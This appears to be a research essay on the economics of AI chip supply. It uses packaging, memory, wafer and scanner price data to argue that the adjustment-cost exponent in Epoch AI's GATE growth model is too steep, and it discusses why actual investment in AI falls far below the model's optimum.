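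A single process is also hard to see in SEMI's industry totals. Sales of packaging equipment grew by only 20.8% in 2025, the year in which TSMC was supposed to double its CoWoS capacity, because most of that equipment goes into ordinary packaging. SEMI expected growth to slow to 9.6% in 2026, which could equally mean that the rush for CoWoS has eased or that makers of cheaper chips are buying less.

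Testing may be the next constraint. Sales of test equipment rose 55.3% in 2025, and SEMI expected them to rise another 31% in 2026. UDN's *SEMI上修半導體市場展望* (2026) reports that chips for high-end computing need more testing time and more test points, and HBM and complex packaging require additional checks. In August 2026 SEMI raised its 2028 forecasts from $20.8 billion to $23.5 billion for test equipment and from $8.6 billion to $10 billion for packaging equipment.

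TSMC does all its advanced packaging in Asia, so a wafer made in Arizona has to travel to Taiwan before it can become an AI chip. The Arizona site will include at least two packaging plants. Mint still called packaging a bottleneck when TSMC broke ground on the fifth fab, and expected the shortage to help Intel, TSMC's main rival in packaging, win customers.

No price for CoWoS is public. TSMC sells it together with wafers, so any premium customers paid for quicker delivery shows up only in its overall margin. CoWoS capacity doubled two years running, and prices from that period could have shown whether the cost curve is steep or shallow.

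### Memory

Manufacturers build HBM from the same DRAM circuits as the ordinary working memory of computers and phones, so they can move wafers from one product to the other. Micron has said that HBM takes about three times as many wafers as the same amount of DDR5, the current standard for ordinary DRAM. At that ratio, a manufacturer that moves 10 of its 100 wafers from ordinary memory to HBM loses 10% of its ordinary memory and gains HBM equal to only about 3% of its original output.

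Buyers of ordinary memory felt the effect in autumn 2025. Reuters reported that Samsung's contract price for a 32-gigabyte DDR5 module rose from $149 in September to $239 in November, a 60% increase. In July 2026, ASML's chief executive told analysts that supply problems were still raising both DDR and HBM prices. Wei had said in June that he expected the industry to find a balance because nobody wanted a third year of pain.

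Prices moved that far because most buyers of memory can't do without it. If a 60% price rise makes customers buy 10% less (the 10% is an illustrative figure), a 10% shortage is enough to raise the price 60%. Wei expected PC makers to respond by fitting less memory and lowering their machines' specifications. When supply can't grow, a price rise resolves a shortage because the customers who value memory least give it up, and everybody else pays more.

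ASML expects its sales of machines to memory makers to grow by more than 75% in 2026, and SEMI forecast in July that sales of DRAM equipment would rise by 39%, to $38.8 billion. Yet SEMI (2026) expected the capacity of all 300 mm memory fabs, including those that make flash storage, to grow only from 4.1 million wafers a month in 2026 to 4.2 million in 2027.

Much of the money goes to converting existing lines to newer generations of memory, which SEMI gives as one reason effective capacity grows slowly. A newer generation stores more on each wafer, so counting wafers would understate the growth in memory supply, just as counting scanners understates the growth in lithography capacity.

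ASML's chief executive said that memory makers also planned several very large new fabs, which would open in phases over the coming years. Until those fabs open, memory makers' output depends on how quickly they can convert old lines and how they divide wafers between HBM and ordinary DRAM. ASML's managers said higher DDR prices had recently drawn some capacity back from HBM. AI chip designers therefore have to compete with PC and server makers for wafers.

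The growth in HBM volume is harder to establish. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon more than doubled their spending on chip components in 2025, to $52 billion, and memory accounted for a growing share. So their spending on memory must also have more than doubled, but part of that increase came from higher prices.

### Wafers taken from phones and computers

AI chips still use a small enough share of advanced wafers that their production can grow much faster than fab capacity. TSMC told investors in January 2026 that AI accelerators had brought in a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue. Epoch AI's figures imply a similar share. If memory accounted for between half and two-thirds of the $52 billion, the four designers spent $17–26 billion on everything else, mainly logic wafers and packaging. That is 13–20% of TSMC's annualized revenue, which was about $132 billion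 based on $33 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

Some of that money pays for packaging, and other firms also make advanced wafers, both of which lower AI's share of the world total. But TSMC's revenue includes older chips that AI designers hardly use, and excluding those raises the share. A reasonable estimate is that AI accelerators used about 15% of the world's advanced wafers in 2025, with a plausible range of 10–20%. The share has probably risen since. AI accelerators use close to 100% of HBM, because few other products use such expensive memory.

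Suppose capacity for advanced wafers grows by 18% in a year, and phones, computers and other products keep the wafers they had. AI chips get all the growth. If they started with 15 wafers out of 100, they now have 33 out of 118, an increase of 120%, even though the industry built fabs at a modest pace. In general, if AI's share is s, total capacity grows by g and other products lose a fraction c of their wafers, AI's wafers grow by

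(g + (1 − s) × c) / s

The table uses g = 18% to show how quickly this advantage disappears.

| AI's share of advanced wafers | Growth of AI wafers if other products keep theirs | Growth of AI wafers if other products lose 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 120% | 177% |
| 30% | 60% | 83% |
| 50% | 36% | 46% |
| 80% | 23% | 25% |

If capacity grew by 18% every year and all the extra wafers went to AI, AI's share of wafers would rise from 15% to 28% after one year and to 48% after three. Annual growth in AI's wafers would fall from 120% in the first year to 46% in the third. A modeller who looked only at the first year might conclude that the world can double its output of AI chips cheaply, and would greatly overestimate growth in the fourth year.

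Reallocating wafers to AI chips has a low cost at first because the first users to give up wafers are those who value them least. A phone maker might keep last year's processor in its cheaper models, with little loss to its customers. Later, AI chips have to displace products that people would pay a lot to keep. The cost of reallocation therefore rises with AI's share of wafers, but it doesn't appear in chipmakers' accounts because it falls on the buyers of other products. Wei has acknowledged that rising component costs are putting pressure on consumer markets, Observer reported.

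Reallocation helps only with bottlenecks that AI shares with other products. HBM makers can take wafers from ordinary DRAM, though they get far fewer bits from each wafer, as Micron described. Chipmakers can't do the same with packaging, because AI chips already use most of the CoWoS lines. This may be why packaging and memory held back AI chips before logic wafers did. Reallocation also explains how spending on components could more than double in 2025 while advanced capacity grew by about 15%.

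### What the prices reveal

Memory makers and TSMC both faced more demand than they could meet and responded differently, but neither's prices measure the cost of expanding.

Nearly all of the 60% increase in Samsung's memory prices between September and November was scarcity rent, the part of a price above the seller's real cost. Samsung made its memory in the same fabs in both months, with much the same staff and machines, so its costs can't have risen by 60%.

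A modeller who treated the 60% as an adjustment cost would therefore greatly overstate the cost to society of growing quickly. The price does show, however, that no manufacturer could produce much more memory within a few months at a reasonable cost, since any firm that could have done so would have earned far more. It also signals to manufacturers that new fabs will be profitable.

TSMC's prices err in the other direction, by understating scarcity. As an invented example, suppose TSMC sells 100 wafers at $20,000 each, its customers want 150 at that price, and only a price of $35,000 would reduce their orders to 100. The actual price is then $15,000 below the one that would match demand to supply. Rationing moves this scarcity rent from TSMC to the customers who receive an allocation, because they can buy wafers at $20,000 and sell the resulting chips at prices that reflect the shortage.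 Customers who receive no allocation lose sales, and nobody records that loss as a cost of chips.

A buyer's view of the shortage depends on its place in the supply chain. TSMC's accounts show that its prices have risen by perhaps a fifth relative to its costs, but cloud companies, which see high prices for AI chips, might suppose that advanced wafers are very expensive to produce.

The best measure of what it costs to expand quickly would be what suppliers spent to produce the last additional unit, and ASML's results come closest to showing this. ASML raised its output of EUV scanners by 48% without a visible rise in unit cost. This is one good piece of evidence that a supplier with spare room can grow by half in a year quite cheaply. It is weaker evidence about a supplier that has already filled its cleanrooms, or about ASML's component makers, whose costs don't appear in ASML's accounts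 until it renews its contracts with them.

The table brings the episodes together. The growth rates are for output or net capacity and not for the stock of AI chips.

| Episode | Growth in quantity | Change in price |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers, 2025 | 15% (forecast) | TSMC's price relative to its cost up about 9% |
| Advanced logic wafers, 2026 | 18% (forecast) | TSMC's price relative to its cost up about 19% by the third quarter |
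| EUV scanners, 2026 | 48% in low-NA machines | about 0% per machine |
| EUV scanners, 2027 | 30% in machines, about 45% in printing capacity (planned) | first increases due, size undisclosed |
| CoWoS packaging, 2024 | about 100% (target) | not published |
| CoWoS packaging, 2025 | about 100% (target) | not published |
| HBM, 2025 | unknown; spending on memory by four AI chip designers more than doubled | not separable from quantity |
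| Ordinary DRAM, September to November 2025 | little possible in two months | 60% on Samsung's 32-gigabyte DDR5 module |
| All 300 mm memory wafers, 2027 | 2% (forecast) | not yet known |

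## What values of the two parameters the evidence supports

In GATE's formula, the cost multiple m = (1 + ax)^(χ − 1) relates the price of the last unit to the addition rate. Once we choose a timescale, we can therefore solve for the exponent from how much the price rose and how much faster the industry expanded.

### From a price rise to an exponent

Suppose the addition rate goes from x₀ to x and the price rises by a factor r. Dividing one cost multiple by the other gives

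r = ((1 + ax) / (1 + ax₀))^(χ − 1)

Taking natural logarithms and rearranging gives

χ = 1 + ln r / ln((1 + ax) / (1 + ax₀))

The exponent χ is high when a small expansion needs a large price rise. With a timescale of 2 years and nobody adding anything at the start, if the industry adds 100% in a year and the price is 1.5 times normal, χ is 1 + ln 1.5 / ln 3, or about 1.4. If it adds only 20% and the price is three times normal, χ is 1 + ln 3 / ln 1.4, or about 4.3.

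The formula is exact only if buyers pay what the last unit costs to supply and the change in demand moves the industry along a fixed supply curve. The AI boom is a good example of such a change, but suppliers were also building new plants and improving their methods, which shifted the curve. If the price stays flat for that reason, the exponent looks lower than it is.

The starting rate x₀ matters as much as the price, and it can be misleading, as packaging shows. Epoch AI estimates that packaging fell from 19% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 15% in late 2025. Total component spending rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. If packaging's share fell steadily, spending on it roughly doubled, from about $4 billion to about $8 billion. TSMC was aiming to double its CoWoS capacity in the same period, so the price per wafer seems to have barely changed.

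That is not evidence for a low exponent. TSMC aimed to double capacity in 2024 too, so x₀ and x are equal, and the formula predicts an unchanged price for any value of χ. A useful comparison would need the price from before the boom, which isn't public.

### What the episodes imply

The next table applies the formula to the supply chain's recent expansions. Growth in output or net capacity stands in for the addition rate.

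| Episode | Addition rate, from and to | Price factor r | χ at a = 1 | χ at a = 2 | χ at a = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers, 2024 to 2026 | 0% (assumed) to 18% | 1.30 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Logic wafers, 2025 to 2026 | 15% to 18% | 1.19 | 7.8 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| EUV scanners, 2025 to 2026 | 0% to 48% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CoWoS packaging, 2025 | 0% to 100% | at most 2.5 | at most 2.3 | at most 1.8 | at most 1.6 |
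| HBM, 2024 to 2025 | 0% to 50% (both assumed) | 1.75 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary DRAM, September to November 2025 | 0% to 6% a year (both assumed) | 1.60 | 9.1 | 5.1 | 3.2 |

The exponents range from 1 to 9, compared with 3 to 5 in GATE. Most of the spread comes from differences in how well each episode fits the formula's conditions.

The two rows for logic wafers describe the same boom. With a timescale of 2 years, the exponent is 1.9 if advanced capacity wasn't growing in 2024. It surely was, and a 2024 growth rate of 10% would raise the exponent to 3.1. Comparing 2026 with 2025 gives 4.9, because the 19% price rise then corresponds to only three percentage points of extra growth. SEMI's forecasts aren't accurate enough to support that estimate. If the actual growth rates were 13% in 2025 and 20% in 2026, the exponent would be 2.7.

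The price factors for wafers are uncertain too. The effect of fuller fabs on TSMC's margin pushes the exponent up, and TSMC's rationing pushes it down. If a price 75% higher would have cleared the queue, as in the earlier invented example, the 1.9 in the first row would become 3.7. But that price would reflect how much buyers want wafers, and the cost of expanding could be far lower. Wafer prices are also only indirect evidence of the price of new fab capacity, since most wafers come from fabs finished years ago.

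The formula applies best to ASML's scanners, because output was flat in 2025, which makes x₀ about zero, and then rose sharply in 2026. GATE's defaults would have made the last scanner 7.5 times as expensive, but ASML's price and unit costs barely changed. Even if the price per machine had risen by 5% unnoticed, χ would be only about 1.1. The case is weaker evidence about growth beyond ASML's 2023 output and about prices in newer contracts.

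The method does not give a sensible cost curve for ASML's 2027 plans, in which growth in the number of machines slows from 48% to 30% while prices start to rise. A higher price at a lower addition rate gives an exponent below 1. ASML is probably raising prices late, in response to a shortage that already exists.

We don't have packaging prices from before the boom, but TSMC's margin limits how large the premium could have been. In 2025, TSMC as a whole charged 2.5 times its production costs. If packaging was no more profitable than the rest of its business, and if the whole markup was a premium for speed, χ is at most 1.8 with a timescale of 2 years. GATE's defaults imply a multiple of 27 at that speed. This is better evidence than the flat price between 2024 and 2025, though it depends on the assumption about packaging's profitability.

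The HBM row is very weak evidence because nobody has published how much of the growth in memory spending was volume. Epoch AI's cost shares imply that this spending rose by a factor of about 2.6 in 2025. If volume doubled, the price rose by about a third and χ is 1.2 at a timescale of 2 years. If volume grew by 50%, as in the table, χ is 1.8. If volume had also grown by 40% the year before, 50% growth in 2025 would give a χ of 6.3.

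The formula divides by zero if output doesn't grow, so for ordinary DRAM the table uses an assumed output increase of 1% in two months, or 6% a year. The price rise was nearly all rent and makers had only two months to respond to it, so the resulting exponents aren't suitable for a model with one-year steps.

### GATE's defaults against the growth of AI compute

A better test uses the whole market for AI chips, for which GATE's formula gives a definite prediction. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's AI compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Epoch AI also finds that the compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. These two figures agree, because when additions grow at a steady rate, total capacity eventually grows at the same rate.

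These estimates count chips sold and don't subtract the ones that fail. Growth of 2.6-fold a year is a continuous rate of 0.96, and adding GATE's 0.3 for depreciation gives an addition rate of 1.26. With GATE's defaults, the last chip then costs 43 times the ordinary price. In one-year steps, the addition rate is 1.9 and the last chip costs 111 times the ordinary price.

For earlier years, the same calculation using the quarterly sales in Epoch AI's database gives the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s sold by the end of 2023 and 6.9 million by the end of 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, to about 20 million.

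| Period | Growth of AI compute | Addition rate (continuous) | GATE's cost multiple (continuous) | GATE's cost multiple (one-year steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.4-fold | 1.78 | 94 | 584 |
| 2025 | 3-fold | 1.40 | 55 | 176 |
| Year to autumn 2026 | 2.6-fold | 1.26 | 43 | 111 |

The 2024 multiples are somewhat too high because the database leaves out chips sold before 2022 and, until 2024, chips from most makers other than Nvidia and Google.

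Actual prices have been very different. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. At GATE's assumed ordinary price of $30,000, the last H100 of 2025 should have cost $1.6 million. If the market price of $26,000 already included the premium, the ordinary price would be about $475.

Margins put an upper limit on the premium. The same price data imply that buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, or about $180 billion excluding Huawei's. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent $52 billion on components, so their chips sold for about 3.5 times what the parts cost. If every component supplier also charged 2.5 times its production costs, as TSMC did, the final price was about 8.7 times the cost of production before either markup.

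Treating all of that as a premium for speed greatly overstates the premium, since Nvidia's markup also pays for research and TSMC was earning a margin above 54% before the rush. Even this overstated figure of 8.7 is less than a sixth of the 55 that GATE's defaults predict for 2025. Putting 8.7 into the formula gives an upper limit on the exponent for each timescale.

| Multiple in 2025 | χ at a = 1 | χ at a = 2 | χ at a = 4 |
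|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (the chip designers' whole markup) | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 8.7 (the suppliers' whole markup as well) | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 55 (GATE's defaults) | 5.6 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

With GATE's timescale of 2 years, the exponent can be at most 2.6, which is below the lowest value the model's users can choose. The same calculation for 2024, when chips sold for about 5 times the cost of their components, also gives 2.6. Keeping χ at 4 would require a timescale of about nine months or less, but GATE's minimum is a year. GATE's range does contain one pair that passes, an exponent of 3 with a timescale of 1 year, which implies a multiple of 5.8.

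The ceiling could be higher for several reasons. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts the true figures for most chips and quarters within a factor of about 1.5 of its estimates. If buyers spent 1.5 times the estimate on chips, the ceiling at a timescale of 2 years would be 2.9. If suppliers charged only the average cost of the year's chips, rather than the cost of the last one, it would be 3.3. But GATE's average multiple for 2025 is 18.5, still more than twice the observed markup. The costs of building a fab in a hurry also reach TSMC's accounts slowly, as it writes off the machines, so part of the premium may appear in later years.

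Rationing is a weaker objection than it seems. A rationed price is below what buyers would pay, but it is normally still above the cost of making the last unit, because a firm has little reason to make chips at a loss. A firm may accept a loss for a while to keep a customer, but a chain of firms with rising margins probably isn't doing that.

### Tests that use changes in price

In GATE, the multiples also fall as growth slows, by 42% between 2024 and 2025, but the actual price of an H100 fell by 7%. With a timescale of 2 years, the formula gives χ = 1.4 for a 7% fall. Even 1.4 may be too high, because a newer generation of chips was pulling down the H100's price.

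One comparison supports GATE's range for χ. Epoch AI estimates that the chips buyers chose in 2025 delivered 91% more performance per dollar than those they chose in 2024. GATE's starting rate of hardware progress is 27.5% a year. If the rest of the improvement came from a shrinking premium, χ would be 3.2, which is inside the range.

But Epoch AI attributes the jump to the arrival of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and price-performance had been nearly flat until mid-2024. The longer record suggests that GATE's rate of hardware progress is too low. Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was at its launch in 2016, an improvement of 49% a year, which is also the average for 2023 to 2025. Using 49% instead of 27.5% lowers the exponent to 2.4.

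However, the steady 49% can't show that the premium is small. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's total computing power has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. That growth rate alone gives a GATE multiple of 35, and a rise from 35 to 55 over several years would only slightly affect each year's price-performance. AI compute has always grown fast, so there is no period of slow growth to compare with the boom.

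The hourly rental price of an AI chip, however, rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, while growth in the stock was slowing and GATE's multiple should have been falling by a fifth. Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause is OpenAI's and Anthropic's expansion. It expects that a shortage, if it comes, will raise what people pay for the most capable AI, particularly for agents that work on long documents. Rents on installed chips respond immediately to demand from AI companies, whatever new chips cost to make, so they are weak evidence about χ.

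### Why the gap is so large

Measured in logarithms, more than half of the growth in purchased AI compute in 2025 came from better chip designs. Spending on AI chips rose by about 63% after inflation, while performance per dollar rose by 91%. GATE's formula applies the premium for speed to growth from better designs too, even though that growth requires few extra fabs.

Reallocation explains much of the rest, at least for logic wafers. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used only about 12% of advanced logic production in 2025. At that share, 18% more capacity could raise AI's wafers by 150% if all of it went to AI. A single designer's output can grow even faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips at about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, up 65% in three months. Nobody can build a fab in three months, so the additional wafers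 came from existing capacity.

Neither explanation works for packaging. The same four designers already took more than 90% of CoWoS and HBM supply by value in 2025, and each chip still needs packaging, however good it is. TSMC had to add capacity and apparently doubled it, but nothing like a 27-fold cost appears in its accounts. The default parameters are too steep for this stage.

The stock-based exponents above don't carry over to a model with separate fabs. Addition rates in such a model are closer to 18% for logic and 100% for packaging, so the same prices would imply different exponents.

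### A lower exponent

The easiest repair is to keep GATE's formula and lower the exponent χ. With a timescale of 2 years, an exponent of 2 gives a multiple of 3.8 for 2025, which would mean that the chip designers' whole markup was a premium for speed. An exponent of 1.5 gives 1.9, so about half of the price would be premium. A range of 1.5 to 2 is therefore reasonable for a model that has to run now, with 2 near the highest value consistent with the prices. This range is a judgement about one boom. Knowing Nvidia's normal markup would narrow it, but that markup is hard to observe because the company's AI business has never had a normal year.

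A low exponent could mislead because it assumes the conditions of 2024 to 2026, when chipmakers could still shift wafers from other products to AI and ASML had empty cleanroom space.

The best data for estimating a single exponent would be TSMC's contract prices for CoWoS wafers from 2022 to 2026, or toolmakers' menus like Intel's from a year of high demand.

### A curve that is flat and then steep

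The episodes look less contradictory if the cost curve has a bend in it. Expansion may cost almost nothing extra while suppliers have spare room, then become very expensive when one scarce input runs out. Bertolotti and colleagues needed a limit of this kind in their version of the chip boom after 2020. A simple formula for it is

m = 1 + (x / c)^n

where c is the addition rate at which the scarce input runs short and n is a large number. With c at 50% a year and n at 10 (both invented), the multiple is 1.001 at an addition rate of 25%, 2 at 50% and 59 at 75%. A researcher who measured this industry at 25% and used GATE's formula with a timescale of 2 years would conclude that χ is 1.0. One who measured it at 75% would get 5.4. Scanners in 2026 and memory in late 2025 could be such a pair.

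This shape fits engineers' descriptions better than a smooth power function does, and it would matter most in the years of very fast growth that interest AI forecasters. But c can change. If ZEISS had had another year's warning, for example, ASML's limit on immersion scanners in early 2026 would have been higher. A modeller who fixed c at today's value would forecast a limit that suppliers may be able to raise.

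Estimating c requires data on monthly output, the share of capacity in use, and prices on new contracts, from both below and above the capacity limit. Prices on old contracts don't show when capacity runs out. Some of this data may come from ASML over the next few years. It hopes to reach 110 scanners a year in its existing cleanrooms. If its unit cost jumps near that output but not before, that would suggest a bend in the cost curve.

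### A separate curve for each stage

Since a finished AI chip needs logic, memory and packaging, a model could give each stage its own curve and add up the costs. The result would depend heavily on each stage's share of spending. In late 2025, memory made up 63% of component spending and logic only 13–14%. If rushing raised the price of memory by 60%, components would cost 38% more, and the finished chip would cost about 11% more if designers kept the same markup in dollars. The same 60% increase for logic wafers would add only about 2% to the chip's price.

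So a high exponent for logic adds little to chip costs at moderate expansion speeds, whereas the memory curve affects the cost of every chip. At high speeds, logic's small share of component costs does less to limit the increase. If the last logic wafer cost 27 times the ordinary price, component costs would rise by about 350%.

Separate curves can also represent a bottleneck that changes over time. Epoch AI identifies packaging as the major bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025, after which pressure shifted elsewhere. A single exponent has to average over these phases, so its value would depend on which years the data cover.

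Some of the quantity data for such a model exist. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks how many logic wafers, how much CoWoS capacity and how much HBM the leading designers used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. This gives eight observations per stage, all from a period when all three were scarce. Contract prices for each stage and the total capacity added worldwide each quarter are missing. A researcher who instead calculated prices by dividing Epoch AI's estimated costs by its estimated volumes might only recover the assumptions behind those estimates.

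### A timescale that changes

The timescale a could also change as the industry does, because when toolmakers expand, later expansions of chip production become easier. ASML plans to raise its output of EUV scanners by 30% in 2027, while advanced fab capacity may grow by about 18%. If a were proportional to fab capacity divided by the yearly supply of scanners, it would fall by about 9% a year at these rates, from 2 years to 1.8 after one year and 1.65 after two. The proportionality is a guess, and scanners are only one of the scarce inputs.

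Larger purchases, by contrast, may raise *a*. Epoch AI's essay on lead times describes how long a single AI lab would have to wait at different levels of spending. Buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year. At $30 billion, the lab depends on chipmakers significantly upgrading a fab, which takes about two years, including 12–18 months for the delivery of machines. At around $300 billion, it depends on new cutting-edge fabs, which take four to five years. A lead time isn't the same as *a*, but if *a* followed these figures, it would grow about tenfold between the smallest and largest purchases. With quadratic costs and an addition rate of 50%, the cost multiple would then rise from 1.25 to more than 3.

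If the timescale a can change every year, a modeller with one price a year can always choose values of a that reproduce the prices exactly, for any exponent above 1, provided the prices are above normal. Such a fit would prove nothing, so the timescale has to be estimated from data other than chip prices, such as the yearly output of toolmakers, the number of crews trained to install their machines, or the time that comparable projects take when the owner isn't waiting for demand. Those series would have to cover at least one slowdown as well as a boom, because a supplier's capacity and its customers' orders have been rising together since 2024.

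## What the parameters do to forecasts of AI growth

Prices from the current boom fit an exponent of roughly 1.5 to 2, while GATE uses 4. The exponent determines how much compute a given sum buys, and therefore how soon AI could take over more of the economy's work. But it affects the dates less than one might expect, and it doesn't explain why companies invest so much less than the optimal amount in GATE.

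### How GATE's planner decides when to buy

Each year the planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, and research on hardware and software to maximize the discounted value of people's consumption. Buying chips early brings automation forward, but buying them later is cheaper because the expansion is less rushed and hardware has improved.

Suppose the planner considers buying some compute this year instead of next year, and its ordinary price is $1. This example assumes 10% interest and uses GATE's rates for depreciation (30%) and hardware progress (27.5%). The compute that survives the year saves the planner 50 cents of next year's spending, in today's money. If nothing is rushed, the purchase has to earn the other 50 cents in its first year. If the cost multiple is 27 in both years, it has to earn $13.50.

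But in GATE's formula, the adjustment cost depends on additions relative to the existing stock, so a larger stock makes later additions cheaper. At an addition rate of 1, this saving is worth another $8.50 to the planner, so the purchase has to earn only about $5. Installed chips don't help anyone build a fab, so real buyers get no such saving and don't have the planner's reason to buy early.

### The $25 trillion result

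Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the optimal AI investment for 2025 in GATE is $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The announcement of *GATE* gives a figure of nearly $20 trillion and calls it unrealistic. With GATE's default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Growth can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% when AI has automated 50–70% of them.

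The planner spends so much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI do that work. As a rough check, suppose full automation is ten years away and the interest rate is 10%. A year of that labor is then worth about $19 trillion today, so spending $25 trillion pays off if it brings automation forward by about 1.3 years.

Suppose GATE's planner spends the whole $25 trillion on compute and the existing stock is worth $100 billion at ordinary prices, which matches one of the estimates that GATE cites. Under GATE's cost curve, the planner then gets chips that would ordinarily cost only $284 billion. The last H100 costs about $9 million, and another trillion dollars would add only about $3 billion worth of chips. With an exponent of 2, the same $25 trillion would buy $1.5 trillion worth, and with 1.5 it would buy $4.1 trillion worth. The planner would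 choose a different budget if chips were cheaper, so these figures show only how much each dollar buys.

### How far the parameters move the dates

*GATE* lists the adjustment costs of compute among its highly uncertain inputs, but Epoch AI doesn't appear to have published any runs that vary χ or a. Potlogea and Ho varied other things, such as how easily some tasks can substitute for others.

In a rough estimate from the formula, the addition rate is constant when the compute stock grows at a steady rate, so spending stays in proportion to the value of the stock. The stock's growth rate then depends only on how fast spending and hardware efficiency grow. The parameters χ and a determine how large the stock is at any time, and therefore when it reaches a given size.

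Suppose spending on compute grows by 23% a year, in line with GATE's economy in 2027, and hardware improves by 27.5% a year. The compute stock then grows by 57% a year. GATE also starts with software improving by 70% a year, so effective compute (raw compute multiplied by software efficiency) grows about 2.7-fold a year. The table shows how much the stock and the dates change under different parameters if spending follows the same path.

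| χ | a (years) | Compute stock compared with GATE's defaults | When effective compute reaches a given level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no adjustment cost) | any | 6.3 times | 1.9 years earlier |
| 1.5 | 2 | 4.8 times | 1.6 years earlier |
| 2 | 2 | 3.6 times | 1.3 years earlier |
| 3 | 1 | 3.3 times | 1.2 years earlier |
| 4 | 1 | 2.3 times | 0.8 years earlier |
| 4 (default) | 2 (default) | 1 | – |
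| 5 | 4 | 0.09 times | 2.4 years later |

Replacing GATE's exponent with 2 therefore moves the dates by a little over a year, and varying it across GATE's entire permitted range moves them by up to 3.6 years. GATE also lets users set the training compute needed to automate every task anywhere between 10³³ and 10⁴¹ operations. At the same growth rate, it would take 19 years to get from one end of that range to the other. A forecaster with limited time would learn more from studying the training requirement than from refining χ.

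The estimate has two weaknesses. The planner would change its spending if chips became cheaper, and the start of a boom is very different from steady growth. The $25 trillion example gives a fivefold difference between exponents of 4 and 2 in the first year, compared with 3.6-fold in the table.

### Why companies invest so much less

Buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, less than 1% of the $25 trillion GATE predicts. High adjustment costs can't explain the gap. If they did, buyers would be spending trillions and getting few chips at dozens of times the ordinary price, but prices are also far below what GATE predicts. Lowering the exponent to fit the prices makes the low spending harder to explain, because cheaper chips would be an even better investment.

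Uncertainty about returns is a more promising explanation. Potlogea and Ho tested it with two optional parts of GATE. One makes the planner undervalue research, as a firm does when rivals can copy its ideas, and it barely changed first-year investment. The other adds a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks. With both switched on, first-year investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%. That is still around $16 trillion, roughly 80 times what buyers spent on chips in 2025.

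The test probably understates the effect of uncertainty. GATE's planner learns what AI can automate only by training larger models, so it gains nothing by waiting, whereas a real investor can wait and learn from a rival. Suppose a $1 trillion project has an even chance of paying back $3 trillion or nothing. Investing now gains $500 billion on average. If the investor waits a year for a rival's results to show whether the project will succeed, a successful project might pay back only $2.4 trillion because it starts late. But the investor avoids spending $1 trillion on a failure, so waiting gains $700 billion on average and is the better choice, even though investing now would also be profitable.

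Finance limits investment too. In GATE, the world's gross savings are about 27% of output, or $30 trillion, and the planner would put more than four-fifths of that into AI. The planner can reassign the money, but an AI company has to persuade lenders and shareholders. Epoch AI notes that when Sam Altman of OpenAI tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

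Potlogea and Ho also suggest other possible causes, namely fear of future regulation or taxes, the unknown cost of robots for physical tasks, and a dislike of bets with unknown odds. They can't identify the main cause, but they think the result is at least some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

If uncertainty is holding back investment, convincing evidence that AI is profitable should raise orders sharply, and a customer's promise to buy should persuade a chipmaker to build. If high adjustment costs are holding it back, the same evidence should mostly raise prices, and promises to buy would have little effect. The AI boom partly fits both explanations. Orders have risen enormously since 2023, but TSMC is short of wafers, partly because it doubts its customers' combined forecasts. Uncertainty and limited finance probably explain why the world spends billions on AI chips rather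 than trillions, while limits on capacity explain why this year's buyers can't get all the chips they order.

### Whether longer lead times will slow AI down

Epoch AI argues that investors' caution and build times together would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. Labs face waits well before they need new fabs. A lab can rent less than $30 million worth of compute almost at once, but a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three.

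The size of the delay depends on the assumed lead time. OpenAI had a little over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and reaching a $1 trillion cluster takes 1.8 tenfold increases, or 5.3 years at 2.2-fold growth a year. If each tenfold increase adds a year of lead time and the delay is counted once, the cluster would arrive 1.8 years later, in about 2032 or 2033.

The forecast reaches 2035 only if the delays accumulate. Suppose the lab expands 2.2-fold in each round, a round takes one year at first, and each round starts only after the previous one finishes. As the rounds lengthen, the total delay grows to 4.9 years. With Epoch AI's lower figures of eight and four months per tenfold increase, the same calculation gives about 2034 and 2032.

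The argument applies to a lab's total compute. Epoch AI expects that labs could still increase the compute in their largest training runs fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a bigger share of their total compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that fabs are slow to build, but cites an estimate that a single company could own 10–40% of the world's data-centre AI chips. A training run in 2030 could then use 100,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, the leading language model of 2023, while current trends require only 10,000 times as much. The report concludes that chip production probably won't slow the growth of the largest training runs before 2030, provided investment continues.

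Events in 2026 support Epoch AI's build times but not its assumption about waiting. TSMC's third Arizona fab should take the four or five years that Epoch AI allows for a new cutting-edge fab, but TSMC has nearly 20 facilities in progress and is not waiting for each one to pay off. The recent slowdown in global AI compute growth fits the argument, but growth also tends to slow after a very rapid increase. The compute of a single lab would be a better test. With the one-year rounds assumed above, OpenAI's annual compute growth should have fallen from 2.2-fold to about 1.8-fold by mid-2026.

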